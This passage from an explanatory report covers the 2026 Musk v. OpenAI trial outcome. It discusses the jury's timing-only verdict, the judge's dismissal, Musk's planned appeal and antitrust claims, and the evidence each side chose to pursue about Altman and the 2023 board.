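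The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a trust, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Law360 wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI and its executives, which is accurate about liability but easy to misread as a finding that they had behaved well.

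The jurors had to assess only Musk's account of what he had known and when. The deadline for suing also had nothing to do with the old board's complaints. Musk was not suing over the disputed statements and omissions, almost all of which date from late 2022 and 2023, well within three years of the lawsuit.

The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it. She accepted it at once, dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said a short written ruling would follow. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which was why she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

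Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had unquestionably enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but that also means his accusation remains unproved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf".

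### Where the appeal stands

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune. When someone should have discovered a wrong is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings backed by solid evidence.

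The Oakland case was not over, though, and both sides turned at once to a possible second phase on Musk's antitrust claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought the trial testimony about fierce competition in AI would make those claims harder to prove. In July, Gonzalez Rogers issued an order that could lead to a hearing on them, despite her evident skepticism (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). A losing party usually can't appeal until the judge has disposed of every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them, so the antitrust claims may delay Musk's appeal.

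As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the charity claims, and it is unclear from public reports whether Musk has filed that appeal. In July, his company xAI gave notice of a separate appeal over the dismissal of its trade-secret suit against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That case does not concern the 2023 board. If Musk won an appeal on the deadline, a court might hear his charity claims on the merits, but it still would not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

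### What Musk's lawyers looked for

Musk's aims influenced which evidence came out under oath. He was accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves with Microsoft's help, so his lawyers had strong reason to pursue Altman's investments, the ownership of the Startup Fund and the messages with Microsoft during the week of the firing. They had much less need to establish exactly what the safety panel had approved by December 2022, or what the board's minutes said about it.

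Gonzalez Rogers also repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions on the subject, Law360 reported. That was reasonable in a case about a charitable trust, though several of the directors' complaints concern safety reviews. Jurors heard about those reviews from McCauley and others, but the trial was a poor setting for working out who had approved what.

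Shivon Zilis, who described the board's alarm at the launch of ChatGPT, is the mother of four of Musk's children. According to Ruwitch, OpenAI's lawyers highlighted messages that appeared to show her keeping him informed about the company's decisions after he left the board. Her description of the board's mood therefore deserves some caution, though Toner's account of the launch does not depend on it.

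OpenAI had its own reasons to be selective about evidence. Its lawyers helped Altman somewhat by showing how little Sutskever had checked. They could have helped him more with a document showing that he had told the directors about the fund, or that the panel had approved all three GPT-4 features by the time he said it had. If OpenAI has such a document, it has not made it public.
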